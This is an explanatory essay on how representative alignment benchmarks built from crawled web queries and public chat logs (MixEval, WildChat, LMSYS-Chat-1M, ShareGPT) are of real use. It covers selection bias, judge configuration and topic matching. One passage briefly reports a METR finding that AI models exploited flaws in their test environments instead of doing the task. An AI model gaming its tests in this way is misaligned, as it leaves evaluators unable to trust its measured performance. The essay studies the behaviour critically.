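# How well alignment benchmarks built from crawled queries and existing datasets represent real use

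## What are these benchmarks, and what would make one representative?

A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs and a rule for scoring a model's responses. An alignment benchmark is meant to show whether a model does what people want, or whether it avoids harmful and dishonest behaviour. The models are mostly large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the inputs are mostly written questions and requests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 LLM benchmarks, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. Researchers can't observe helpfulness directly, for example, so they choose some requests, count the good answers, and hope the count tracks how helpful the model is.

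A short program can check the final number in an arithmetic problem against an answer key, but it can't grade a cover letter or advice about a dispute with a landlord. Human graders are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the answer, follows written grading instructions and returns a verdict.

The wording of those instructions can substantially change a model's measured failure rate. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark. A single judge model then graded the answers under twelve versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate was 13.3% under one version and 37.5% under another. It had the highest rate of the six models under every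 version, but models in the middle of the ranking changed places. Zhang had no human labels to compare against, so the experiment can't show which wording is right. Any failure rate, including those in the rest of this section, depends on the judge and its instructions.

### Two senses of "alignment"

An "aligned" model can mean one that follows instructions and gives answers people like (helpfulness), or one that avoids causing harm and tells the truth (safety). *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a common definition that combines the two, taken from earlier work by Askell and colleagues: an aligned model is helpful (it solves the tasks people give it), honest (it gives accurate information and signals how confident it is) and harmless (it isn't offensive or discriminatory, and it refuses dangerous requests). These goals can conflict. For example, a model that writes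 an excellent phishing email on request is helpful but not harmless.

Many benchmarks labelled "alignment" measure only helpfulness. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) observed that common alignment evaluations test helpfulness or instruction-following, and examined two popular ones. MT-Bench uses an LLM to judge answers to 80 multi-turn questions. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of users, who put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. For a couple of dozen chat models, the paper compared scores on each benchmark with a general capability score extracted from tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena. Ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the two "alignment" measures looked much like capability tests.

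Those models are old now and the exact figures have probably changed, but people still prefer competent answers, which is what produced the figures. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) still describes preference voting as rewarding perceived helpfulness and only weakly constraining factual correctness, honesty and safety. Early training research had a similar emphasis. According to *Alignment for Honesty* (2023), most alignment work up to then focused on helpfulness, some on safety, and very little on honesty. So a good helpfulness score doesn't show that a model is safe, however realistic the test questions are.

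### Where the questions come from

Writing thousands of test questions by hand is tedious, and the results tend to be recognizable as tests. Benchmark makers often collect existing material instead, from four kinds of source.

Search engines are one source of queries. *Natural Questions*, by Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, is a question-answering benchmark built from real, anonymised Google queries, such as "what color was john wilkes booth's hair". These queries are far from representative of everything people type into Google. The team kept only queries of eight words or more that several users had issued within a short period. Each query also had to match one of a few grammatical patterns, and Google had to return a Wikipedia page among its top five results. The selection left out questions that begin with "how to". The paper describes the sampling procedure as a probability distribution: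 the team draws a query, runs the search, and draws again if no Wikipedia page turns up. This lets readers see what the benchmark is a sample of more clearly than most benchmarks do.

Web pages are another source, since people post questions on forums and help sites. MixEval, by Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024), starts from crawled queries, which are questions that software extracts automatically from public pages. Benchmarks can also draw on chat logs, which are stored conversations between users and a chatbot. The best-known public collection is probably WildChat, which OpenAI has tried as a substitute for its own private conversations. The last source is earlier datasets, which MixEval also uses. The questions it gives to models come from older tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

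All of this material is real in that people wrote it for a purpose. But people ask chatbots for different things than they ask search engines, such as "make this email less rude", and those who post on forums aren't a representative sample of the people who use AI models at work.

### Representative of what?

Whether a benchmark is representative depends on what it is supposed to represent. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Measurement to Meaning* that validity depends on the claim someone draws from a score, as well as on the test. Solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems is decent evidence that a model can solve linear algebra exercises from a textbook, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert. In their safety example, an evaluator who counts a model's harmful answers to high-stakes medical questions learns something about its safety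 in medicine, but much less about whether it is ready for deployment in general.

A claim's *target population* is the set of uses it is about. For a claim about how a chatbot behaves in ordinary use, the target population is its production traffic, meaning the conversations people have with the deployed model, which its developer usually keeps private. For a software company choosing a coding assistant, it is whatever the company's programmers will ask. A benchmark is *representative* of a target population if its makers drew the items so that results on the sample estimate results on the whole population. The standard method is to use a probability sample, in which every conversation has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Neither a crawl of public web pages nor a log of conversations that some users agreed to share is a probability sample of these populations.

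The requirement is uncontroversial. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) lists it among the few validity conditions that LLM researchers already know well, along with a large enough test set and test items independent of the models being tested. Four more terms describe how a benchmark can fall short.

*Selection bias* is error that arises because some users or requests are more likely than others to enter the data. If programmers share their chats more readily than people asking about a divorce, a benchmark made from shared chats will over-represent coding requests.

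A *coverage gap* is a part of the target population with no examples in the benchmark. This is worse than having too few examples, because an evaluator can give extra weight to a few divorce questions but can't do so if there are none.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the property it is said to measure. A benchmark can lack it even if its queries are a perfect sample of real use. For example, if the judge rewards long answers, the score is partly a measure of length.

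*External validity* is the degree to which a result holds outside the test, here in deployment. Selection bias, coverage gaps and changes in what users ask for after the benchmark's release all threaten it, as does a model that detects a test and behaves better in it.

*New Report*, released in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, its performance across the larger population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate because the benchmark's questions are only one sample from that population, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy. The distinction is a useful correction to how people report scores, but the larger population still consists of questions similar to those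 in the benchmark. If a benchmark is mostly code, generalized accuracy also mostly measures performance on code.

### What the wrong mix does to a score

The cost of an unrepresentative mix is easy to write down. Sort requests into types and call a type x. Let p(x) be the share of real use that belongs to type x, and f(x) the rate at which the model fails on requests of that type. The overall failure rate in real use, which is the quantity a user or regulator would like to know, is

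Σ p(x) f(x)

where the sum runs over all the types. A benchmark has its own shares, q(x), so its score is Σ q(x) f(x). Subtract one from the other and the benchmark's error is

Σ [q(x) − p(x)] f(x).

Take three types of request and two models, with invented numbers.

| | Share of real use (p) | Share of benchmark (q) | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 50% | 30% | 1% | 2% |
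| Advice | 40% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Coding | 10% | 60% | 2% | 4% |
| **Overall, real use** | | | **2.7%** | **2.2%** |
| **Overall, benchmark** | | | **2.0%** | **3.2%** |

In real use, model A fails 0.5 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% + 0.1 × 2% = 2.7% of the time, and model B fails 2.2% of the time. On the benchmark, A fails 2.0% of the time and B fails 3.2%. The benchmark therefore makes B look much worse than A, although B fails less often in real use. This can happen without any cheating or judging errors, even if every benchmark item is a genuine user request.

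The error formula shows what causes the reversal. Model A is bad at advice, which makes up 40% of real use but only 10% of the benchmark, and this gap lowers its score by 1.5 percentage points. The smaller share of writing lowers the score by another 0.2 points and the larger share of coding raises it by 1.0, so the score is 0.7 points too low and A looks better than it is. Model B is weakest at coding. The larger share of coding raises its score by 2.0 points and the smaller shares of writing and advice lower it by 1.0 in total, so the score is 1.0 point too high and B looks worse than it is.

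A benchmark whose mix of requests differs from real use misestimates a model's failure rate only if that rate varies across the over- and under-represented types. If the model failed equally often on every type, the error would be zero whatever the mix, because the differences q(x) − p(x) always sum to zero. For rankings, the same condition applies to the gap between the two models' failure rates.

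There is good evidence that results vary with the type of prompt. Jung and colleagues analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models from Chatbot Arena, cast between April and July 2025, and found that the ranking of models changed from one category of prompt to another. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development, which they read as a sign that developers are overrepresented. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also finds that rankings shift across ten prompt categories. The votes measure helpfulness rather than failure rates, but the mix of prompts affects the overall result in the same way. Neither analysis can establish how far the overall ranking would move under the proportions of ordinary use, because vote data show the mix of prompts on the platform (q) but not the mix in ordinary use (p).

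The formula also makes benchmarks look more accurate than they are, because it assumes that f(x) is the same in the benchmark as in real use. If a benchmark's coding questions are harder than the ones people usually ask, its failure rate for coding will be wrong even if its share of coding questions is right. With a coverage gap, f(x) is missing for some x. If the benchmark above had contained no advice requests, an evaluator who knew the real shares exactly could calculate that writing and coding contribute 0.7 points to model A's overall failure rate, but would know only that the other 40% of use contributes between 0 and 40 points.

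The number of items in the benchmark doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more data in the same way does not help. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, demonstrate this with PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which users scored every response for satisfaction, so the true averages are known. They drew samples in which responses that the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then computed averages as though the draw had been random. As the samples grew, the estimates stayed wrong by roughly the same amount, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. Kawano and colleagues quote the statistician Xiao-Li Meng: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." A very small correlation between a response's satisfaction score and its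 being in the sample was enough to produce the effect, with a magnitude of only 0.029 in samples of 5% of the data.

### Stress tests and prevalence estimates

Some benchmarks don't need to be representative. A *stress test* puts a model in difficult, rare or hostile situations to find out whether and how it can fail. HarmBench, for example, has 400 requests on topics such as chemical and biological harm, cybercrime and copyright, and no one assumes that these are typical of ordinary use. A *prevalence estimate* is meant to show how often a failure happens in a target population, so it needs each kind of request in the same proportion as in that population, or a way to correct for the differences.

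A stress test is often the only practical way to study rare and serious failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 100,000 conversations. A representative sample of 4,000 conversations would have about a 96% chance of containing no instance of it. To study the failure with a sample of that size, evaluators have to search for it deliberately.

In the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues note that safety tests before a release generally both stress the model and help to characterise its misbehaviour, including how frequent it will be. The researchers think the usual tests characterise misbehaviour poorly, for two reasons that are easy to confuse. A set of tests may be too narrow, with whole kinds of use missing, or it may misrepresent what people ask because someone deliberately picked prompts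 that were likely to make models fail. Adding new topics doesn't correct this distortion if someone picks the new prompts in the same way.

OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real user prompts that had already led a model to misbehave, illustrate the distortion. Williams and colleagues tested whether scores on these prompts could at least show the direction of change between successive models in the GPT-5 series. In categories of disallowed content where the real rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the scores showed the correct direction in 7 of 13 cases, about what chance would produce. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the result is what one would expect if a new model's failures tend to occur on different prompts from the old one's. Such prompts can still be used to find weaknesses.

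A score from a stress test is not a rate or a ranking for ordinary use. DeepSeek V3's HarmBench scores of 13.3% and 37.5% do not mean that anything like those shares of its everyday answers are harmful. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) applies the same caution to a report in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes models exploiting flaws in their test environments instead of doing the task. Such cases show that the behaviour occurs under particular conditions, but they do not show how common it is.

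Rankings also have to be read with a particular population of users in mind. For a company whose staff spend 60% of their requests on code, 30% on writing and 10% on advice, the benchmark in the table has exactly the right mix, and model A is the one to buy. People who build benchmarks from crawled queries and chat logs usually have a much broader population in mind. Ni and colleagues, for instance, make a claim about p when they present MixEval as a bridge to "comprehensive and well-distributed real-world user queries".

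## How are questions crawled from the web turned into a benchmark?

MixEval, which Ni and colleagues published in 2024, links its benchmark to real user queries in two stages. Software searches a copy of the web for questions that people have written, then replaces each one with the most similar question from a collection of older tests. Models answer only the older questions. The models ranked in the paper, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, are now outdated, but the method is still worth examining in detail because it was an unusually direct attempt to match a benchmark to what people ask.

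### Finding questions in a web crawl

The questions come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Most text on the web isn't a question to anyone, so the team needed a way to detect user queries. At first they simply asked open-source language models to pick out the queries, which worked poorly. With more careful instructions, one model, Vicuna 33B, missed fewer than 1% of the queries in the team's test sets. Vicuna flagged about 20,000 passages in part of Common Crawl, GPT-4 labelled each one as a query or not, and the team trained Vicuna on those labels. The retrained model still found more than 99% of the queries in the test sets, and more than 98% of the passages it flagged were queries. It collected 2 million queries from the web. GPT-4 Turbo then filtered these and sorted them by the kind of input and output they called for, and the team kept only text requests that call for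 text answers.

The team measured accuracy on test sets it assembled from known queries and ordinary text such as Wikipedia. The figures don't carry over directly to the web, where queries are probably much rarer. If half the passages in a test set were queries, a detector with these scores would mistake about 2% of the ordinary passages for queries. At that error rate, if only one web passage in a hundred is a query, the detector would wrongly flag about two ordinary passages for every real query. The GPT-4 Turbo filter presumably removes many of these false positives.

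It is also hard to tell which pages the 2 million queries represent. Ni and colleagues say the queries came from the entire Common Crawl, but in *MixEval-X*, a follow-up for images, audio and video, Ni, Song and colleagues (2024) say the same detector found 2 million queries in a subset of it. The team did not release the crawled queries because they might contain toxic or sensitive material and because publishing them would make future versions of the benchmark predictable. These reasons are reasonable, but outsiders cannot check what the crawl found. Readers of Natural Questions can at least follow its sampling rule.

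### Exchanging them for test items

For each crawled query q, the method selects the test item

f(q) = argmax S(q, b), over all b in B that satisfy θ

B is the pool of existing test items, S(q, b) measures how similar item b is to the query q, and argmax picks the most similar item. The condition θ limits the length of any passage that comes with the item. To compute S, an embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The team scales every list to length 1, then takes the dot product of two lists by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results, so two texts with identical embeddings score 1.

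MixEval draws on a pool of 18 public benchmarks. Twelve cover general topics: MMLU, BoolQ, HellaSwag, ARC, CommonsenseQA, AGIEval, OpenbookQA, GPQA, WinoGrande, TriviaQA, DROP and BBH. The others test mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), programming (MBPP and HumanEval), physical common sense (PIQA) and social situations (SIQA). Matching crawled queries to this pool produced MixEval's 4,000 items, about 95% of them in English. TriviaQA supplies 31.2% of the items, MMLU 21.4%, and DROP, which asks questions about a supplied passage, 12.4%. The remaining 15 benchmarks, including both programming tests, supply the other 35%.

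So the method resamples old exam and trivia questions until their topics resemble those of the web questions. The resulting benchmark depends on the pool as well as the queries. Ni and colleagues found that larger benchmarks generally contributed more items, although narrow ones such as GSM8K contributed less than their size would suggest. Adding another big trivia collection to the pool could therefore change the mix even if people asked the same questions.

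The matching rule also has no minimum similarity, so a crawled question with no real counterpart in the pool is still matched to its nearest neighbour, however distant. This hides coverage gaps, because a kind of request missing from the old tests is replaced by extra items about something else. By contrast, *BenchBrowser* (2026), a tool that searches existing benchmarks for items relevant to a stated use, was evaluated partly on uses that are rare or absent in current benchmarks. Nine language-technology practitioners supplied 20 requests to represent these uses, such as creating charts with the Matplotlib software.

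### What happens to a request for advice

No one outside the team can look up a real pairing, so the request in this example is invented. The test item is a real one from MMLU, which Ni and colleagues discuss in their analysis of models' errors. Suppose the detector finds this on a forum:

> My husband moved out in March and wants to keep the house. We have two kids. He says we don't need lawyers. What should I do first?

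The pool has no requests for help with a separation. A plausible match is the MMLU question "How many men has actress Elizabeth Taylor been divorced from?", with the options five, six, seven and eight.

The topic more or less survives, since both texts are about divorce, but the intent is lost. The woman on the forum is trying to decide what to do, while the exam question asks for a fact about a film star. It also leaves out her children, her house, and her husband's interest in keeping her away from a lawyer. A good adviser would notice that interest, and would ask where she lives because the law depends on it. The stakes are different too, since she could lose the house by following bad advice, while a wrong answer about Elizabeth Taylor would harm nobody. An answer to her would take several paragraphs and could be sound, incomplete, cold or reckless, whereas the model answers the exam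 question with one letter.

Even that letter is open to dispute. MMLU's answer is seven, and models that chose six got no credit. But Ni and colleagues point out that one of Taylor's seven husbands died while married to her, so the answer is six unless death counts as divorce.

In terms of the error formula from the previous section, MixEval tries to bring each topic's share of the benchmark, q(x), close to its share of real requests, p(x). But the failure rate f(x) is now measured on a different task. For divorce, it is how often a model gets facts about divorces wrong, and there is little reason to expect this to equal how often it gives people bad advice about their own. Replacing web queries with questions from existing benchmarks also removes most of what a safety benchmark would look for. If someone on the web asks for help with a crime, the nearest item in the pool is likely to be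 a harmless exam question on a related subject. MixEval can therefore support claims about only one part of alignment, the part of helpfulness that consists of getting answers right.

Ni and colleagues also compared the scores of *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained to be helpful and harmless assistants, with those of the finished chat models from the same series. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.95. They took this as a sign that MixEval could predict people's preferences before the later training happens. It could also mean that the benchmark mostly measures knowledge and reasoning acquired in the first stage, and is largely insensitive to the later training, where developers do most of their alignment work. This second explanation seems more plausible because the test is made largely of trivia and exam questions, although the later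 training did make more difference for some smaller models.

There is still a good case for the exchange. Old test items come with answer keys, so MixEval doesn't need an LLM judge to decide which of two essays is better. GPT-3.5 Turbo only extracts the letter a model chose, or scores a short answer against the key from 0 to 1, which leaves less room for a judge's taste in style or length. According to Ni and colleagues, testing GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $2.30 on MixEval and $25.30 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult Chatbot Arena prompts graded by an LLM judge. They estimate that ranking the same model on Chatbot Arena itself would cost about $2,900, assuming five cents per vote. MixEval's rankings had a correlation of 0.93 with Chatbot Arena's. This makes MixEval a reasonable choice for a team that wants a quick check on general knowledge during training, with a broader spread of topics than MMLU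 or TriviaQA alone.

### The hard subset and the updates

The best models of 2024 answered about 88% of MixEval correctly, which left little room to tell them apart. The team therefore built MixEval-Hard, a subset of 1,000 items. Each item i gets a difficulty score

ξᵢ = Σ μⱼ Aᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over the tested models, Aᵢⱼ is 1 if model j got the item wrong and 0 otherwise, and μⱼ is model j's overall accuracy. A mistake by a strong model thus adds more than a mistake by a weak one. The team then draws items at random with a probability proportional to exp(λξᵢ), so that difficult items are much more likely to enter, with λ setting how strongly difficulty counts. They reject an item if adding it would move the subset's distribution of queries more than a set distance from that of the full benchmark. GPT-4o scored 87.9% on MixEval and 64.7% on the hard version.

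The rejection rule preserves the topics, but selecting questions by difficulty score changes the failure rates by design, so a MixEval-Hard score can't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use. The selection can also be unfair to the models whose mistakes defined the subset. The blogger shash42 gives an extreme example in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* If a benchmark maker keeps only the 30% of questions that one model gets wrong, that model scores zero, while a new model would be expected to score 70% if its errors were unrelated to the first model's. Real models share many of their errors, and MixEval-Hard combines the mistakes of many models, so its distortion should be much smaller. Ni and colleagues acknowledge a mild version of the problem, which is that selecting items from GPT-4 Turbo's results alone may lower that model's score.

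Selecting for difficulty also favours questions with a faulty or ambiguous answer key, because good models are marked wrong on them. At least nine models missed the Elizabeth Taylor question. The team accepts that some of these questions enter the hard subset, but found few when they looked through the errors.

To limit contamination (test items turning up in models' training data), the team planned to refresh the benchmark regularly. Each update draws a new batch from the 2 million crawled queries and repeats the matching, which takes less than a minute. In a trial with five versions and five models, a model's score typically varied by only 0.36 points between versions. Any two versions had almost no crawled queries in common, and the team reports that 85% of the distinct test items across the two appeared in only one. For two versions of 4,000 items, that means roughly 1,040 items, or about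 a quarter of each version, were shared because different crawled queries matched the same test items.

The steady scores are a merit because they show that the result doesn't depend on which sample was drawn. But every version would repeat any bias in the 2 million queries, so the steady scores don't show that those queries resemble real use. Each new draw also takes its questions from public test sets that may already be in a model's training data, and the only remedy is to add newer tests to the pool. In *MixEval-X*, Ni and colleagues concede that refreshing the data reduces contamination without fully solving it.

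According to the project's code page, MixEval was to be updated monthly, and its leaderboard still describes it as dynamic. But most of the models listed there were tested on the 1 June 2024 version, and the newest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out that month.

### The map of topics

Ni and colleagues also compared other benchmarks against their crawled queries. They embedded up to 1,000 queries from each dataset and reduced the embeddings to two dimensions to place each query on a map. They divided the map into 16 regions and had GPT-4 summarise 100 queries from each. Social life, health and entertainment were at the bottom of the map, and programming and mathematics at the top.

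Among the existing benchmarks, Natural Questions, BoolQ and MMLU were closest to the web queries. The team convincingly attributes this to how they were made. The questions in Natural Questions and BoolQ began as Google searches, and MMLU's creators designed it to cover a wide range of topics. Some supposedly general benchmarks were narrow. DROP's questions were mostly about history, politics, sport and population statistics. Chatbot Arena conversations leaned towards technical topics, and Arena-Hard did so strongly. Jung and colleagues likewise found a large share of programming prompts in more recent Arena data.

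"Technical" here means more technical than questions on web pages, though. If people bring more programming problems to an AI assistant than they post in public, some technical lean would make a benchmark more like real use. The map contains only public data, so it can't show whether the lean makes the benchmark more or less like real use.

MixEval overlapped with the web queries more than any other benchmark did. This was nearly guaranteed, because the matching rule selected items whose embeddings were close to those of the crawled queries, and the map is also drawn from embeddings. The overlap confirms that the matching worked as designed, but it isn't independent evidence that the benchmark represents what people want from a model.

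The map also shows little besides topic, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge. The easy and challenging parts of ARC, a set of science exam questions, cover similar topics, but model rankings on the easy part had a correlation of 0.58 with those from Chatbot Arena, which are based on users' votes, while rankings on the challenging part had a correlation of 0.85. BoolQ overlaps well with the web's topics, yet its correlation was only 0.37. GSM8K, which consists entirely of school mathematics problems, reached 0.78. Matching topics is therefore not enough to make a benchmark representative.

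### Are public questions a sample of private requests?

In *Don't Build Random Evals*, a blog post about the ideas behind MixEval, Ni (2024) describes evaluation as an efficient proxy for how well a model will do in real use. MixEval's value as a proxy therefore depends on how well its web queries represent real use.

The main argument for crawling questions from the web is that far more people use the web than contribute to chat datasets. Ni and colleagues note that the internet had 5.4 billion users in 2023, while WildChat and the two Chatbot Arena datasets on their map each came from between 130,000 and 210,000 users. For ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to make public, they use ChatGPT's total of 100 million users. ShareGPT was also the chat dataset closest to the web queries, which they interpret as a sign that queries from larger populations converge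 on the true distribution.

The figures in this comparison count different groups. Those for WildChat and the Arena datasets count the people who used those services. The 100 million are everyone who used ChatGPT, most of whom presumably never published a conversation, and the 5.4 billion are everyone online, including people who have never posted a question on a public page. Neither of these last two figures shows who contributed. Even a true count of contributors wouldn't settle how representative the data are, because a larger sample drawn in a biased way stays biased, as Kawano and colleagues demonstrated with PRISM. ShareGPT's position on the map also has a simpler explanation. ChatGPT was a general consumer product, while Chatbot Arena attracted people who enjoy comparing language models, so the difference may come from the kind of audience and not its size.

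The team describes MixEval as only relatively less biased, and lists detector errors, the way Common Crawl collects pages, and the habits of web users as remaining sources of bias. They also observe that the web queries and ShareGPT differ slightly, so at least one of them must deviate from real use, and both could deviate in the same direction.

People who post a question on a web page expect strangers to read it, unlike people who ask an assistant in private. Employees can't post a confidential contract on a forum to have it summarised, and many people wouldn't describe their marriage or debts there under their own name. Web questions aren't always less personal, since anonymous forums are full of intimate ones, but there is no reason to expect sensitive questions to make up the same share of crawled questions as of questions put to assistants.

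Crawled data and production traffic also differ in how often each question appears. If a thousand people with the same printer fault read one forum thread, the crawl contains the question once, but if they all ask an assistant, it appears a thousand times in the production traffic. A crawl therefore comes closer to counting distinct questions than requests, while the formula for the failure rate in real use is based on shares of requests. Web pages also contain questions that nobody asked, such as the headings a company writes for its own help page, and a detector that looks only at wording may accept them as user queries.

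Many requests to assistants are tasks with material attached, such as a draft to shorten or a spreadsheet formula to repair. Users often follow up with replies like "no, keep the second paragraph", which make sense only in response to what the assistant has just written. People rarely post such replies on public pages, so improving the detector could not recover them.

Later work still uses web questions, but often more cautiously. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) collected about 21.5 million queries from chat logs, forums, search engines and other sources to make training data. When turning these into exercises for a model, it sampled them to match the complexity of requests in four chat datasets, including WildChat. This corrects for one way in which the collection differs from what people ask chatbots, although the chat datasets used as the standard are themselves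 public and self-selected.

Answer keys also distort a benchmark, whatever the source of its questions, by leaving out questions that have no set answer. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, measured a similar effect for a chatbot that answers students' questions from a university faculty's web pages. They compared 1,851 test questions that an AI tool had generated from those pages with 322 questions that students said they had recently needed answered. The students' questions averaged 6.8 words and the generated ones 15.7. Class schedules accounted for 27% of the students' questions and 8% of the generated ones. Every generated question had an answer in the documents, but 49% of the students' questions did not map to any single page, because they needed live data or personal details or were too vague.

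The mismatch would have affected the choice of search system. On the generated questions, the best of three systems put the right page in its top five results 90% of the time, and the worst 82%. On the student questions that had a matching page, all three did so only 53% to 55% of the time, and the system that had looked best was also the slowest. The study covered one faculty with 89 respondents, and its generated questions came from documents, not a crawl, so the figures don't transfer to MixEval. But MixEval also includes only questions with a known answer, so it can't test what a model does when the honest reply is "that depends" or "I can't tell from here".

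Some developers now start from private use instead. *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that research a subject and write a report on it, has 100 queries. The developers modelled 65 of them on what users had asked during a closed test, rewriting them to protect privacy, and generated the other 35 from current web trends. Technology and finance account for 37 of the 100. Models are tested on these queries rather than on the most similar questions from an existing dataset, so more of the original intent can survive. The people invited to a closed test may not ask for the same things as the eventual customers, and outsiders can't check this without the original requests.

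## Whose conversations end up in public chat logs?

Chat logs avoid the substitution that weakens MixEval. They contain people's actual requests to a chatbot, including follow-ups, which a benchmark maker can give to a new model. WildBench takes its tasks from one public log, WildChat, and Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena. But the people in these logs are a small and unusual share of chatbot users, and each log attracted a different group.

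### Free access in return for the transcript

WildChat's creators offered free public chatbots running OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. Users didn't need an account but had to agree, in two steps, to the collection and publication of their conversations. *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports a million conversations from 204,736 internet (IP) addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, continues to the end of July 2025.

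The offer reached some people much more easily than others. The paper warns that visitors to Hugging Face are likely to work in IT, and that members of several Reddit communities may be overrepresented because links to the chatbot circulated there. Someone who used the ChatGPT app to plan dinner had little reason to look for a chatbot on Hugging Face. The paper also suggests that anonymity attracted people who wanted to write things they wouldn't write from a registered account. People with confidential material had reason to stay away because the conversations would be published. The logs therefore probably contain more sexual fiction and fewer employment disputes than ordinary use does.

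Researchers sometimes overlook these limits. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes WildChat as covering "the full range of how people actually use AI", which is hard to reconcile with the dataset's own list of biases. The study kept only the English conversations, 46% of the total, dropped those with adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable content, and analysed 100,000 of the rest. Its failure rates therefore describe only that part of WildChat.

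WildChat has unusually good metadata. Each conversation comes with a time, a country and state, the model version, and a hash of the user's IP address. Researchers can use the hash to group conversations that probably came from the same person, although a whole office can share one address and one person can use several. The metadata don't include age, occupation or the reason for the visit, so researchers have to guess these from the text.

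### People who came to compare models

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected the conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* from a free website that academic researchers built for trying out language models. Visitors could chat with a single model or compare two in the Chatbot Arena, either anonymous models chosen at random or ones they picked themselves. They didn't have to register, and they consented to publication by accepting the site's terms of use. The team regularly published leaderboards of popular models to keep people interested. The dataset contains a million conversations with 25 models, from about 210,000 IP addresses, between April and August 2023.

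Most of the visitors were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test the latest models, and Zheng and colleagues warn that everyday users might behave differently. They sorted prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 groups by topic and found that most of the questions were about coding and software. Three groups consisted of unsafe topics. Two others contained many near-copies of the same template, which people may have submitted in bulk with scripts. The team left such material in so that the data would reflect the real-world distribution. That is a sensible reason not to clean the data, but the data still reflect the use of only one website.

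People's reasons for using a chatbot affect what they type. Someone testing a model may ask a riddle they already know the answer to, just to grade the response. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) contrast people testing models on LMSYS with WildChat users, who mostly came to get everyday tasks done. They describe the LMSYS conversations as shorter, with more edge cases and badly defined tasks. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), which analyses 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, also treats them as evaluation sessions and finds that adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early.

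This contrast is useful but somewhat oversimplified. Nearly half of the LMSYS conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a version of the site's default model, so many visitors may have just opened the page and started typing. WildChat's users also include testers. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of how users react when a chatbot refuses a request, describes the users of both sites as skewed towards enthusiasts and testers, and advises against applying its results to consumer products.

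Each log also has its own peculiar topics. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing both datasets, found a group of WildChat conversations asking for Midjourney image prompts and a group about chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A link posted in a relevant online community could create such a group. A benchmark sampled at random from either log will include some of these requests, even if they are rare elsewhere.

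An earlier release from the Chatbot Arena contains 33,000 conversations with the users' votes. These conversations average 1.2 turns, compared with 2.0 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has no votes. Most people in the Arena apparently asked one question, voted and moved on. A benchmark built from these conversations will have few follow-ups such as "make it shorter", even if it contains many prompts.

LMSYS-Chat-1M also lacks much of the metadata that would help someone correct for its unusual users. Kireyev points out that it has no timestamps or user identifiers, and doesn't record the settings visitors could use to change how random a model's answers were. An outsider therefore can't compare April with August, or tell whether a thousand similar prompts came from one person or many.

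### Conversations people chose to publish

ShareGPT users decided whether to share each ChatGPT conversation after seeing it, so the quality of the answers could affect which conversations entered the log. A competent answer about a washing machine is probably less worth sharing than a very funny, impressive or absurdly wrong one. WildChat and LMSYS users agreed to publication before they typed anything, so the quality of the answer couldn't affect whether their first exchange was included.

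This makes the recorded answers a poor basis for estimating how often ChatGPT failed, even on a single type of request. In the error formula, both the failure rate f(x) and the mix q(x) are wrong. A benchmark maker can avoid part of the problem by keeping only the prompts and collecting new answers. But prompts that once led to remarkable answers may still be harder or stranger than average, and people presumably held back the conversations that embarrassed them. Without a record of what people held back, researchers can't work out how likely a given kind of conversation was to be shared.

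### How the mix compares with ChatGPT's own traffic

Outsiders can't inspect production traffic, but they can see some summaries of it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified ChatGPT messages by topic, by what the user wanted, and by whether they concerned work, and found that use outside work was becoming more prominent. OpenAI also publishes aggregate usage figures, called Signals. Unlike public logs, these summaries provide an estimate of p(x), the shares of real use, at least for ChatGPT and for broad categories.

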